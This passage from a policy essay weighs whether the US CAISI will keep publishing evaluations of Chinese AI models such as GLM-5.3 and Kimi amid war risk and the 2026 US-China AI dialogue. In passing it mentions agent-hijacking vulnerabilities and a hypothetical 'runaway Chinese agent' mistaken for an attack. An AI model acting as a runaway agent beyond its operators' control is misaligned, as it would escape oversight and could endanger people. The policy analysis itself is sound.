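The July assessments suggest that Chinese models may be an exception, and their subject makes them more persuasive. The executive order had set up a classified process for measuring hacking ability, yet CAISI's next three reports all included public findings on that ability. So the classified programme didn't rule out a public one. But the US was at peace with China throughout, and no American commander was asking CAISI to keep a weakness secret for use in battle.

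Based on the two episodes, publication would likely pause at the start of a conflict, because officials would have little time to review reports one by one. Reports on Chinese models could then resume in a narrower form. During a war, officials would probably resume publishing censorship results and general warnings well before details of hijacking attacks.

Other governments might fill part of the gap. Japan's AI Safety Institute released its GLM-5.3 results as a short note and a detailed report, according to 日本時事新聞. That makes it harder for an American official to argue that publishing a similar finding would cause damage. However, Japan and Britain are American allies and would probably coordinate their publications with Washington if they were involved in the conflict.

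### Could better relations end it?

Publication could also end if the two governments were getting on well. CAISI's findings are awkward for Chinese companies, so a US official who wanted a trade agreement could offer to stop publishing them while giving up almost nothing.

*China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that by 24 September 2026 the two countries had held their first talks on AI, as part of their regular trade negotiations. The same round covered tariff cuts and plans for a trade council and an investment council. Discussing AI alongside trade makes it easier to exchange a concession on one for a concession on the other, though there is no evidence that anyone has offered to stop CAISI from publishing its evaluations.

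Xi Jinping made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. He and Trump agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

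Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the launch of the new dialogue, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on 11 November. Six days later, the November talks had not yet taken place, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is unclear whether they later did. Bessent speaks for the US on the dialogue and his department also helps run the classified testing of AI models, so he has some influence over what American testers keep secret.

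Bessent wanted a channel through which each side could promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. It wasn't clear from public statements who would staff it or what would follow an alert. It could keep the US from mistaking a runaway Chinese agent for an attack, but it would be a poor substitute for CAISI's reports. If CAISI told Beijing privately that a Kimi model was easy to hijack, the American companies that had downloaded the model wouldn't find out.

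The approaching summit didn't stop US agencies from publishing. CAISI released its GLM-5.3 assessment six days before Xi's visit began, and the security agencies had published their accusations of distillation earlier that month. Officials who wanted to avoid offending Beijing could easily have delayed both until October.

The record since then is thinner. In early December, NIST listed two newer CAISI publications, one on preparing for incidents during training and testing and the other a draft on measuring how much AI helps people with harmful tasks, but neither assesses a Chinese model. By 6 December, 80 days had passed since the GLM-5.3 assessment. That gap is weak evidence of a change in policy, because CAISI went 140 days between its reports on Kimi K2 Thinking and V4 Pro, long before the summit. The lack of a report on Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, is slightly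 stronger evidence, because the British institute has already published results for it. CAISI has usually taken about a month, so if there is still no report at the end of January, that would be much stronger evidence.

Past US practice suggests that such reports can continue when relations improve. The Pentagon kept publishing *Soviet Military Power* after Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a major arms treaty in 1987, and renamed it *Military Forces in Transition* only for the last edition in 1991. It has also published reports on China's military almost every year since 2000, whether relations were good or bad, because Congress requires both classified and unclassified versions. No such law requires CAISI to publish its assessments, so officials can legally stop them because of a war or a trade deal.
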